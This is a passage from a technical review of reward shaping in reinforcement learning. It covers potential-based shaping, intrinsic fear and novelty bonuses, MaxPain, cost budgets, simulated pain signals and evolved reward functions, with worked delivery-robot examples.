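A potential-based shaping term is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Under the conditions below, adding it to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the potentials are a poor guide to the task.

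The proof uses another telescoping sum. If an episode starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the final term is zero, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The value of each action becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the best action in each state doesn't change.

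In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In an episodic task, the agent can influence where it finishes, so the designer normally sets the potential of every final state to 0. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a learned potential won't meet this condition by itself.

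Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form is safe in every environment. Another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure.

A fear model changes during training, and so would any potential based on it. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials, provided that each step uses the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Replay makes this harder because, as Bahrpeyma points out, the potentials no longer cancel if the program updates only one of the two for a stored step. Updating both with the current model avoids that error, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

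### The robot gets its money back

The delivery robot earns a reward of 10 by the short route past the furnace and 8 by the long route. Suppose the hot zone has a potential of −4, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting.

| Signal | On entering the hot zone | On leaving it | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Potential of −4 | −4 | +4 | 10 | 8 |
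| Plain penalty, w = 1 | −4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

With the potential, the robot still prefers the short route. Even a potential of −400 wouldn't change this, because the robot would lose 400 at the entrance and get 400 back at the exit. Under the plain penalty, the robot loses 4w and never gets it back, so it switches to the long route once w is above 0.5.

The cancellation also holds with discounting. At γ = 0.9, the robot loses 3.6 on entering the hot zone, gains 0.4 for each further step inside, and gains 4 on leaving. These amounts, discounted to the moment of entry, add up to zero however long the robot stays.

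If the robot breaks down in the corridor and this ends the episode, the rule for final states sets the potential to 0, so the robot gets its 4 back just as it is destroyed. For a fear signal to be neutral, the penalty has to be returned even when the fear was justified.

A neutral signal can still affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's starting Q-values. For the robot, the signal works like a pessimistic starting estimate of the hot zone, which experience can later correct. The two versions of the agent also behave identically if they pick their highest-valued action, with or without occasional random moves.

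This result applies to values stored in a table, and neural networks can behave differently. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping work better, although in theory the constant should make no difference.

### Which signals are neutral?

Intrinsic fear can change which policy is best, because no later bonus offsets the fear penalty. Lipton and colleagues therefore needed a bound on how much reward the agent might lose.

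A fixed charge c at every step is potential-based, because the formula gives this charge when every state has a potential of c/(1 − γ). In the grid that Petrowski and Gašić used, nothing the agent did could end the run. Where their simulated pain amounted to a fixed charge, it therefore couldn't have changed which policy was best, so its benefit must have come from better learning.

The agent built by Sanchez and colleagues, whose fear signal responded to single images, received a similar penalty of about half a point per step, but it could escape the penalty by walking into the road and dying. To make the penalty neutral, the designer would have had to penalize death as well. At γ = 0.99, half a point per step forever has a discounted sum of 50, so the penalty for death would have to be 50 points.

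A designer can also phase a signal out, as McDuff and Kapoor did with their predicted pulse. The car's reward then approaches the task reward, so any lasting protection must come from the task reward's penalty for collisions.

The homeostatic reward is partly neutral. For drive D, the reward is D(s) − D(s′). Setting Φ = −D and splitting the last term gives

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

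= [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The bracketed term is potential-based, so it does not change the best policy if the final potential is 0. The remaining term is a penalty for unmet need at each step, equal to (1 − γ) times the next drive, or 1% of that drive when γ = 0.99.

Suppose heat keeps the robot's drive at 4 for ten steps in the corridor and the drive returns to 0 when it leaves. At γ = 0.99, the standing charge totals about 0.38. The short route past the furnace is worth 2 more than the long one, so the robot still takes it with a cost weight of 1 and would switch only if the weight were above about 5.2. If the designer instead subtracted the whole drive at every step, the robot would lose about 38. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between rewarding the level of a score and rewarding its improvement.

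The end of an episode is an exception here too. If the robot finishes with hot motors, its final potential isn't 0, and no later reward offsets the penalty for that heat. A homeostatic reward can therefore change which policy is best, even without discounting.

### Curiosity and aversion

A common novelty bonus gives the agent a reward of 1/√N for a state it has visited N times, so the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that its model of the environment predicts badly. Both bonuses encourage the agent to explore the unknown, whereas a learned aversion makes it avoid what it has learned to treat as bad.

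*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes such signals as corrections to an agent's estimate of its prospects. The paper divides those prospects into the value of information, which is the extra reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned, and the value of opportunity, which is what its present situation would be worth if it had learned nothing. Novelty bonuses encourage agents to gather information that standard algorithms undervalue. Repulsive signals, such as a penalty for bending a robot's joints too far, correct an agent that is too optimistic about risky states, and learned fear fits best in this group.

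Rewarding rare events and penalising surprise can both mislead an agent. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) cites agents that lingered beside deadly hazards in a game because encounters with them were rare and so earned a high bonus. A noisy television can hold a curious agent's attention for a similar reason. According to Lidayan and colleagues, an agent penalised for surprise may instead stare at a wall, even when its environment is safe to explore.

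Novelty bonuses usually fade as the agent visits more places. Aversion can sustain itself, as avoidance did in the injury model, so it is more likely to have a lasting effect on the policy. Combining the two might help, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that some intrinsic objectives can make up for each other's failures.

Adding a learned internal signal doesn't guarantee better results. In one experiment in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ordinary PPO agent earned an average task reward of 4.66, while agents with a learned avoidance signal earned 1.9 to 2.8 and those with a learned approach signal earned 1.4 to 2.1. The approach agents also collected 39 to 47 points from the signal itself, so they did far better than the ordinary agent under their combined reward, which clearly favoured different behaviour.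 The avoidance agents had a negative combined reward, so they may simply have learned badly.

### How much do bonuses change behaviour?

A lower score could mean that an agent prefers something else or that it has learned less, so Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared where agents went as well as how much reward they got. They trained PPO agents on small grid worlds with a novelty bonus, a curiosity bonus or a bonus for acting unpredictably. They mostly chose maps that an agent could learn without a bonus, to have a normal policy for comparison.

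They also tested Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a correction described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). GRM adds the bonus to the reward and subtracts all of it by the end of the episode, which preserves the best policies if the bonus doesn't depend on future actions. The table shows how far each agent's movements differed from those of an agent with no bonus, from 0 for identical to 2 for completely different. The second number in each pair is the result with GRM.

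| Bonus | Locked door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Unpredictability | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to the normal policy in five of the twelve cases and moved it further away in seven. This is consistent with the theory that GRM preserves the set of best policies, because agents can still learn different policies from that set. In the empty room, for example, an agent can reach the goal by several routes of nearly the same length, and agents with GRM earned about as much as those without it, or more. The normal policy was also an imperfect standard, since the agent without a bonus failed to learn the two door tasks in two of its ten runs. Two agents trained separately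 without a bonus would also differ somewhat by chance, and these figures are hard to interpret without knowing by how much.

The effect of a bonus on reward depended on the environment. In the four rooms, nearly every agent with a bonus earned less on average than the agent without one. On a larger version of the locked-door map, only agents with the novelty bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. Ferrao and Cunha (2025) also found mixed effects in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A bonus for causing changes helped their agent in Crafter, a complex survival game, but could lower its reward in simple grid worlds.

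### Taking the bonus back

The simplest correction gives the agent the bonus as usual and subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues tested it on the smaller locked-door map in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). At the setting where the bonus most often changed the best policy, the corrected agent learned the task in 1.26 million steps and then took about 51 moves per episode. The agent with the plain bonus needed 6.07 million steps and then took 62 moves. Without a bonus, the agent never learned the task.

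At the weakest setting, the agent learned faster with the plain bonus than with the corrected one. The agent without a bonus learned slowest but ended up with the shortest episodes. These results also depended on first subtracting the average bonus from each individual bonus. Without that adjustment, the correction failed at the two stronger settings, probably because the large final penalty taught the agent that places reached late in an episode were bad.

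Forbes and colleagues think the delay helps because the agent takes a long time to learn that pursuing the bonus gains it nothing. An agent that learns this sooner may stop exploring before it has solved the task.

Lidayan and colleagues object that an agent's knowledge doesn't become worthless when an episode ends. They instead define the potential over the agent's whole history, so it can carry over between episodes. They prove that if this potential is bounded and never falls during training, the best policy under the shaped reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task, because the potential's remaining increases become too small to matter.

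The Mountain Car experiment tested three ways of using a car's distance from the bottom of a valley as a learning signal. The car has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other, and it loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. When the car was rewarded for its current distance, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential didn't change the car's final aim, but it didn't help the car learn faster either, possibly because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far as the potential helped the car learn faster without changing its final aim.

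A designer could use this approach to reward an agent for getting better at predicting danger. The reward would encourage it to learn about hazards, but wouldn't give it a lasting reason to avoid them.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a correction that uses the agent's value estimates. If a bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one for the task, the program adjusts the bonus until it no longer does. Bahrpeyma reports that the correction kept the benefit of exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, where earlier corrections did no better than leaving the bonus out.

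### When the task reward leaves out the harm

These corrections all protect the task reward as the designer wrote it. That suits a novelty bonus, which is meant to help the agent find the reward, but it may defeat the purpose of a cost signal. The delivery robot's task reward doesn't include heat damage, so these methods preserve the policy that goes past the furnace. If a designer applied the value-based correction to the heat penalty and the robot's estimates were accurate, the correction would cancel enough of the penalty that the robot still preferred the short route.

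Only a signal that can change the best policy can make the robot prefer the long route. Such a signal can also ruin the task by keeping the robot in its dock or making it avoid harmless grey tarmac. A designer has to use some standard outside the task reward to decide whether a change of preference is useful or harmful, because the two can't be told apart mathematically.

The dilemma is less severe when the task reward already accounts for the harm. In Adventure Seeker, a fall ends the game and the player loses all future reward, so the best policy already avoids the edge. The agent needs help learning and remembering that policy, not a new preference. A potential-based version of intrinsic fear might provide that help without making the player too cautious. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it is about which policy is best, not whether a neural network forgets it.

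The delivery robot's designer could add the missing harm to the task reward as a penalty for measured heat damage, and use predicted heat only as a potential. The penalty would determine how much damage matters, and the potential would warn the robot before damage occurred. A wrong prediction could slow the robot's learning but wouldn't change which route was best. The robot would still have to suffer some damage before it learned how large the penalty was.

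## Should cost be subtracted from reward or kept separate?

A plain heat penalty makes the delivery robot take the long route because the robot learns from a single number, its reward minus the weighted cost. A designer can instead have the robot learn reward and cost separately, and combine them only when it picks an action or checks a limit. This makes the agent more complicated, so it is only worth doing if it brings some benefit.

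### The case for one sum

If the penalty is large enough, an agent with one sum will already put safety first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it has to be. In this setup, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step forever. Suppose an agent past the point of no return always reaches an unsafe state within H steps. Safe actions are then worth more than unsafe ones if

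C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The formula compares two extreme cases. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max for H steps before the losses begin. After a safe action, it can earn at least r_min forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 and about 1.73 if H is 100, because discounting shrinks a disaster that takes longer to arrive.

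The agent can also estimate for itself the penalty it should receive in an unsafe state. In *ROSARL* (2023), it does this by tracking the lowest and highest rewards and values so far. One test used ordinary Q-learning in a small world with lava.

Both methods need a clear boundary between safe and unsafe states, but heat varies continuously. The formula also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

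Subtracting a penalty can also make learning worse. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, trained neural networks to move a robot's arm to a target. When the network received a damage signal as an extra input, it made smaller errors, registered less damage and needed fewer movements. Punishing the network with negative reward tended to make all three worse. The damage signal may have been more useful as information about the arm's state than as a penalty.

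### Expecting the best reward and the worst pain

Q-learning values each step by the best action available next, so a penalty for one action doesn't spread back to earlier steps while a better action is available. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, argue that these best-case predictions don't always produce the safest behaviour. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns a separate worst-case prediction for punishment.

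Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning*, give the update rules as

Q_r(s, a) ← Q_r(s, a) + η_r [ max(r, 0) + γ_r Q_r(s′, a′) − Q_r(s, a) ]

Q_p(s, a) ← Q_p(s, a) + η_p [ max(−r, 0) + γ_p Q_p(s′, a_w) − Q_p(s, a) ]

Q_r predicts reward and Q_p predicts pain. The agent's next action is a′, and a_w is the action that looks worst in the new state, meaning the one with the lowest value of Q_r − Q_p. The agent uses the same combined score to choose its actions. (Elfwing and Seymour scale the two predictions first, whereas Fujita and colleagues simply subtract one from the other.)

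If the bottom square in Murphy's column carries a penalty of 1, MaxPain with γ_p = 0.9 gives pain estimates of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the downward moves, counting back from the bottom. The agent gets an early warning even though it could still turn round.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and on a delayed version of the Mountain Car task. They report much safer behaviour and better learning, especially early on.

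The pain prediction can understate the worst case, because a_w depends on reward as well as pain. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and a pain of 4, and another gives no reward and a pain of 1. Their combined scores are 6 and −1, so the second action counts as the worst, and the agent passes back a pain of 1 instead of 4. The agent can therefore fail to predict, from several steps away, a danger that comes with a large reward. The split-reward design in *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) computes the two prediction errors entirely separately.

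An agent doesn't need two value functions to be pessimistic. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe β-pessimistic Q-learning, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a mixture:

(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)

With β = 0.2, a choice between 0 and −1 has a value of −0.2, so some of the penalty now spreads back to earlier states. But the value of a choice between 1 and 0 drops from 1 to 0.8, because the agent is also pessimistic about reward. The best argument for learning reward and harm separately is that MaxPain can be pessimistic about harm while remaining optimistic about reward.

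Fujita and colleagues compared a modified MaxPain with their own network, which applies what it learns in one place to similar places nearby. Early in training, their network found rewards faster and avoided painful walls more efficiently than MaxPain and the other methods that didn't generalise. Applying what an agent learns about pain to similar places may therefore help as much as storing it separately from reward.

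### MaxPain with neural networks

Deep MaxPain uses neural networks, and mixes two policies instead of two values. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, give the combined policy as

π(a|s) = w π_reward(a|s) + (1 − w) π_avoid(a|s)

The first policy seeks reward, the second avoids pain, and w is between 0 and 1. If w is fixed at 0.5 and the reward-seeking policy always steps off a cliff, the agent will step off at least half the time, however bad the fall. In their maze experiments, Wang and Uchibe instead gave control to whichever policy had the larger absolute predicted value in the current state.

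They also studied the worst-case rule by itself in a nine-by-nine maze where the only reward signal was −0.1 for hitting a wall. With the usual maximum, every state had a value of 0, because the agent could always avoid the walls. With the minimum and γ = 0.9, states beside a wall had a value of −1, which is the discounted cost of hitting the wall forever. States one step further away had a value of −0.9, and the safest had −0.81. An agent that used these values to avoid pain soon found two safe places and stayed there for long periods, so avoiding pain isn't enough to get a job done.

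Wang and Uchibe's own algorithm, soft Deep MaxPain, replaces the hard maximum and minimum with

(1/κ) log [ average over actions of exp(κ Q(s, a)) ]

The result is close to the maximum when κ is very large and close to the minimum when κ is very negative. As κ approaches 0, it becomes the plain average. For two actions with values of 0 and −1, the result is about −0.38 at κ = 1 and −0.62 at κ = −1. The designer can therefore choose how pessimistic the pain estimate is by setting κ.

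An agent that avoids pain collects few examples of it, much as a safe DQN loses its examples of disasters. Wang and Uchibe keep separate replay buffers for reward and pain. A step is more likely to go into the pain buffer if a pain-seeking policy would have been more likely than a reward-seeking one to take it.

Wang and Uchibe tested the methods on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in three mazes. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. Soft Deep MaxPain generally took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain or a DQN. Separate buffers usually helped, but in the three-room maze a single buffer led to fewer collisions. They ran each method only five times and reported results for the best value of κ in each maze, which favors methods that have a κ to tune.

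A soft version of Q-learning that combined reward and pain into one sum also avoided collisions well in two of the three mazes. It averaged over actions instead of taking the maximum, so some of the benefit attributed to learning pain separately may come from that change.

In *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習*, Aotani (青谷) describes a related design for robots that choose from a continuous range of movements. In a pushing task, an ordinary agent emphasized safety so much that it never learned to push. The agent with separate reward and punishment learned the task and was just as safe.

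### Fear as a bias on choice

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, keep reward and punishment together in an ordinary Q-value and add fear separately. A second value function, V_p(s), learns only from punishment. The agent then scores its actions as follows:

withdrawal actions: (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s)

other actions: (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

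The higher an action's score, the more likely the agent is to choose it. The cost weight ω runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the Q-values are 0.5 for going forward and 0.2 for withdrawing, and V_p is 0.4. At ω = 0.1, the scores are 0.45 for going forward and 0.22 for withdrawing. At ω = 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.30, so the agent prefers to withdraw.

Punishment counts twice in this model, since Q already includes it. A large later reward can outweigh the punishment in Q but can't erase the fear in V_p. The agent has to know in advance which actions are withdrawals. In the simulations, it learned this from pre-training in the same environment with only punishments, which stood in for evolution.

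The weight depends on how surprised the agent has been recently:

Ω ← (1 − k) Ω + k |δ|

ω = min(cΩ, 1)

Here δ is the Q-learning prediction error, so Ω is a running average of its size. In the main simulation, k was 0.06 and c was 6.5. An agent that keeps making errors of about 0.05 has a weight of about 0.33, and the weight falls as its predictions improve.

Under this rule, good and bad surprises both raise the weight. In the main grid world, the goal gives a reward of 1 and a painful square costs 0.1. The weight starts at 0, and the first painful step raises it to only about 0.04, while the first arrival at the goal adds about 0.39. The agent therefore has almost no fear when it first meets danger, and becomes much more fearful after it reaches the goal.

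Mahajan and colleagues ran agents with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for 1,000 episodes. A weight of 0.5 was the safest of the three, but it took more steps than 0.1. At 0.9, the agent had trouble finding the goal and did badly on both pain and speed. The flexible weight was nearly as safe as 0.5 and much faster. It settled at 0.42 instead of falling toward zero, because 10% of the agent's moves went wrong and kept surprising it. An agent in an unpredictable but harmless place would likewise stay cautious if it had any fear.

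The researchers tuned the flexible rule separately for each environment, so they claim only that some settings work. They also accept that an ordinary agent made more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly.

In a T-shaped maze, a fixed fear bias also changed what the agent preferred. The left arm gave a reward of 0.1, while the right arm gave 1 after a painful stretch with a cost of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and the agent without fear chose the two about equally often. Agents with a stronger fear bias chose the smaller reward more often.

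To test the model in people, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 healthy volunteers play a virtual-reality game with electric shocks. A jellyfish appeared and changed to one of four colours, and the player had to touch it or pull back. For two colours, the correct response avoided a shock 80% of the time. For the other two, the chance of a shock was initially 50% whatever the player did. Halfway through, the shocks for these colours became controllable as well.

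Players got an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with about 120 for random choices and 66 for perfect ones. Simple measures of players' choices and reaction times didn't show a statistically significant fear bias. The evidence for one comes from models fitted to the same data, in which a flexible fear weight predicted players' behaviour better than a fixed one. The biggest improvement came from adding a constant preference for touching or withdrawing, unrelated to learned fear.

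The fitted fear weight fell during the game, as the theory predicts. But the game only became more controllable, so a bias that faded with practice alone could produce a similar fall. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable over time.

### A limit instead of a price

A designer may find it easier to say how much heat the robot can tolerate than how much reward a unit of heat is worth. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent's goal is to maximise its reward while keeping its average cost within a budget. Mahajan and Seymour point out that this requires both a budget and a cost the designer can measure.

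Suppose the delivery robot's average heat cost per trip must not exceed 1. The short route earns 10 and costs 4, and the long one earns 8 and costs nothing. If the robot takes the short route on a share p of its trips, its average cost is 4p, so p can be at most 0.25. The best it can do is take the short route a quarter of the time, which earns

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5

The usual way to find this mixture is to turn the limit back into a price. The robot maximises

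reward − λ (cost − budget)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each trip, the program raises λ if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under budget, but never below 0. The multiplier is a learned cost weight, and the budget determines where it settles.

Here λ settles around 0.5. When λ is lower, the robot takes the short route, which is 3 over budget, so λ rises. When λ is higher, the robot takes the long route, which is 1 under budget, so λ falls. A short trip raises λ three times as much as a long trip lowers it, so λ stays steady on average when one trip in four is short. At exactly 0.5 the two routes are worth the same, so λ alone gives the robot no reason to choose this mixture over any other.

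The multiplier also measures how much reward the robot would gain per unit of extra budget. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 would let the robot take the short route half the time, which would raise its average reward by 0.5, to 9. If the reward for the short route were 1,000 and the budget stayed at 1, λ would rise to 248, but the robot would still take that route on only a quarter of its trips.

A limit on the average doesn't protect the robot on any one trip. If a heat of 4 ruins the motors, the designer needs a limit for each trip instead. The multiplier also usually starts low, so the robot goes over budget while it is learning the right multiplier.

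### Feeling, remembering and changing the work

A robot can't learn by trial and error how fast its body wears, because every trial wears it further. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies agents that face this problem within a single lifetime. It is a single-author preprint, and all its results come from simulations.

In the main example, a floor layer divides each year between eight types of working day, some of which are hard on the knees. The worker's knee has a fixed resistance to wear, which the agent never observes. Pain reveals only how much the current work hurts, and it gets stronger as the knee wears out. For each type of work j, the agent estimates its pay y_j and its felt cost c_j, and chooses the share of time a_j that solves

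maximise Σ a_j y_j, subject to Σ a_j c_j ≤ τ

Maass derives the cost ceiling, τ = 0.38, from the mechanical stress at which the joint starts to fail. Maass prefers a ceiling partly because subtracting cost from reward would require choosing a weight for the cost.

The agent assumes that work it hasn't tried has no felt cost. When the felt cost of heavy work reaches the ceiling, the agent moves to the untried job with the highest reward, even if another job has a lower felt cost. An invented example with three jobs shows why the agent also needs a memory. Heavy work has a reward of 10 and a felt cost of 0.8, medium work has a reward of 8 and a felt cost of 0.6, and light work has a reward of 6 and a felt cost of 0.1. For simplicity, the felt costs don't change with wear.

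| Year | Agent that remembers every job | Total felt cost | Agent that remembers only last year | Total felt cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all heavy | 0.80 | all heavy | 0.80 |
| 2 | 48% heavy, 52% medium | 0.70 | 48% heavy, 52% medium | 0.70 |
| 3 | 48% heavy, 52% light | 0.43 | 48% heavy, 52% light | 0.43 |
| 4 | 40% heavy, 60% light | 0.38 | 48% heavy, 52% medium | 0.70 |
| 5 | 40% heavy, 60% light | 0.38 | 48% heavy, 52% light | 0.43 |

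By year 4, the first agent has learned all three costs and stays at the ceiling. The second has forgotten that medium work hurts, so it keeps going back. An agent that forgot even last year's pain would treat every job as painless and never change its work.

Maass ran each strategy on the same 2,000 simulated knees, from age 16 to a maximum of 65. A career ended when the worker could no longer produce half of a healthy worker's output. The last two rows come from agents trained with PPO on a population of knees.

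| Strategy | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, ignores pain | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain, remembers only the last period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Trained on a population, no pain signal | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained on a population, with pain and memory | 59.9 | 32.9 |

Pain and the longer memory together added 4.4 years to careers, but pain without the longer memory added only about one. Workers without the longer memory went back to heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career, while those with it never did. Careers got longer for 69.3% of workers and shorter for none, although 23.1% produced less over their careers.

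Sparing the knee from the start gave the longer career, 61.5 years. Maass considers the comparison unfair because a new worker wouldn't know which jobs were gentle. A robot's designer may well know this and could then use the simpler rule, though the robot would produce somewhat less.

Training on many knees had a similar effect. The trained agent reached 59.2 without a pain signal, and adding the signal gained only 0.65 years while reducing its output by 0.54. A pain signal therefore helps a robot much less when its designer has already learned a good work schedule from a large fleet.

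A simulated care robot that lifts patients kept its safety certification for 51.5 months without a pain signal and 323.3 months with one. Adding memory to the signal shortened this by 34.2 months. The robot could work out the cost of every activity at once from its motors, so it didn't need to remember the pain signal from each one. In a simulated rover, whose wear followed predictably from its load, simple caution gave most of the benefit and the signal added only 14.6 months.

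Maass predicted that a pain signal would help when a threat is hard to predict, easy to avoid and very damaging if ignored, and built a simulated fleet of machines to test this. With no added randomness in training, agents with both the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory. At the default setting, the agents missed the level of protection that Maass had specified in advance.

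The knee results also depend on the job. The simulated day is harder on the knee than the days researchers have measured in real workers, and a work rule capping the exposure would remove the advantage. Maass also withdrew several of the study's results after failing to find the runs behind them.

The knee experiment doesn't show that a ceiling on felt cost works better than subtraction, because Maass didn't run the same agent with a weighted felt cost subtracted from its reward. Subtraction would have the same trouble with untried work, since the agent assumes such work has zero cost, and zero times any weight is zero. The large gain came from remembering a separate cost for each activity, and an agent could subtract those remembered costs from its reward just as easily as compare them with a ceiling.

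## Who should set the signal: the designer, evolution or learning?

Maass's simulated workers learn how much pain each job causes, but Maass chose the formula for pain and the limit on how much they accept. A designer could instead leave such choices to simulated evolution or a learning algorithm, though either would need some measure of success.

### The optimal reward problem

A reward function usually does two jobs: the designer judges the agent by it, and the agent learns from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what happens if these are two different functions. The designer then faces what researchers call the optimal reward problem:

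choose the reward r that maximises E[ designer's score for a lifetime spent learning from r ]

E is the average over the environments the agent might face. In an engineering task, the score could be the total extrinsic reward, and in a model of evolution it could be the number of offspring. The score covers the agent's whole lifetime, including its mistakes while learning, so a reward that leads to good behaviour quickly can score higher than one that leads to perfect behaviour late.

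The designer's score is the best reward for an agent with unlimited data, memory and computing power. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen internal reward can partly make up for an agent's limits.

For example, the delivery robot earns 10 on its short route and 8 on its long route. Suppose the furnace also causes wear that the designer has to repair 30 steps later. The repair costs 1 on half of the trips and 5 on the other half, and only a robot that plans 30 steps ahead can tell which it will be. The table gives the designer's average score per trip, with and without an immediate internal penalty of 3 for heat.

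| Robot | No heat penalty | Heat penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans 10 steps ahead | 7 | 8 |
| Plans 30 steps ahead | 8.5 | 8 |

The short-sighted robot never foresees the repair, so without the penalty it always takes the short route. With the penalty it always takes the long one, which is better on average. The far-sighted robot, without the penalty, takes the short route only when the repair is cheap, and the penalty stops it from taking that route even then. The best internal reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and a penalty that helps one agent can harm another that plans better.

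Potential-based shaping wouldn't help the short-sighted robot in the same way, because leaving the corridor would cancel the penalty. The optimal reward problem allows rewards that change which policy is best, because a limited agent may never find the best policy for the original score.

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards by trying every candidate in a set. This works only for simple rewards, such as a preference for certain objects.

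### Letting evolution choose

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each simulated creature inherited two neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that rated its situation. During its life, the creature adjusted its action network to reach situations with better ratings, while its evaluation network stayed fixed. No programmer specified which situations were bad, but creatures with misleading evaluations learned the wrong things and tended to leave fewer offspring.

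Populations that combined learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They linked its extinction to an effect they called shielding, in which a good action network protects a bad evaluation network from natural selection.

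A creature might inherit a strong reflex to run from predators and an evaluation network that rates being near predators as good. Learning gradually weakens the reflex, but if the creature has offspring before its behaviour changes much, it passes on both. Selection acts on what creatures do, so it can't remove an evaluation that hardly affects their behaviour. If later generations live longer, or are born with a weaker reflex, they have time to learn to approach predators.

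Robots could have the same problem. If a built-in controller always turns the delivery robot back near the furnace, a fault in the robot's learned heat signal may go unnoticed until someone removes the controller. To find the fault earlier, the designer has to test the signal with the controller switched off, preferably in simulation.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, use the term "motivation system" for the mechanism by which an animal judges how its actions affect its reproductive success. Pain is one of their examples. They argue that this system has to evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates. Shielding is an example of what can happen when one changes without the other.

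Newer simulations give the researcher less control over selection. In many earlier ones, a central program compared the agents and picked the parents of the next generation. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each agent's chances of giving birth and of dying depend instead only on its own age and energy level. A child inherits its parent's reward function, which covers food and movement, and learns throughout its life to earn more of that reward while it hunts for food. Reward functions that help the population grow should therefore spread. The researchers don't need a fitness formula, but they still choose the rules for birth and death, which have much the same effect.

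*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) deals with worlds in which the behaviour needed for survival changes over time, partly because other agents are changing. Agents in these worlds can't replay their past choices and improve on them. The rewards keep evolving because a reward that works now may not work later.

Evolution corrects a bad cost signal when the agents that have it die or leave fewer descendants, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a fleet of delivery robots.

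### Learning the reward by gradient

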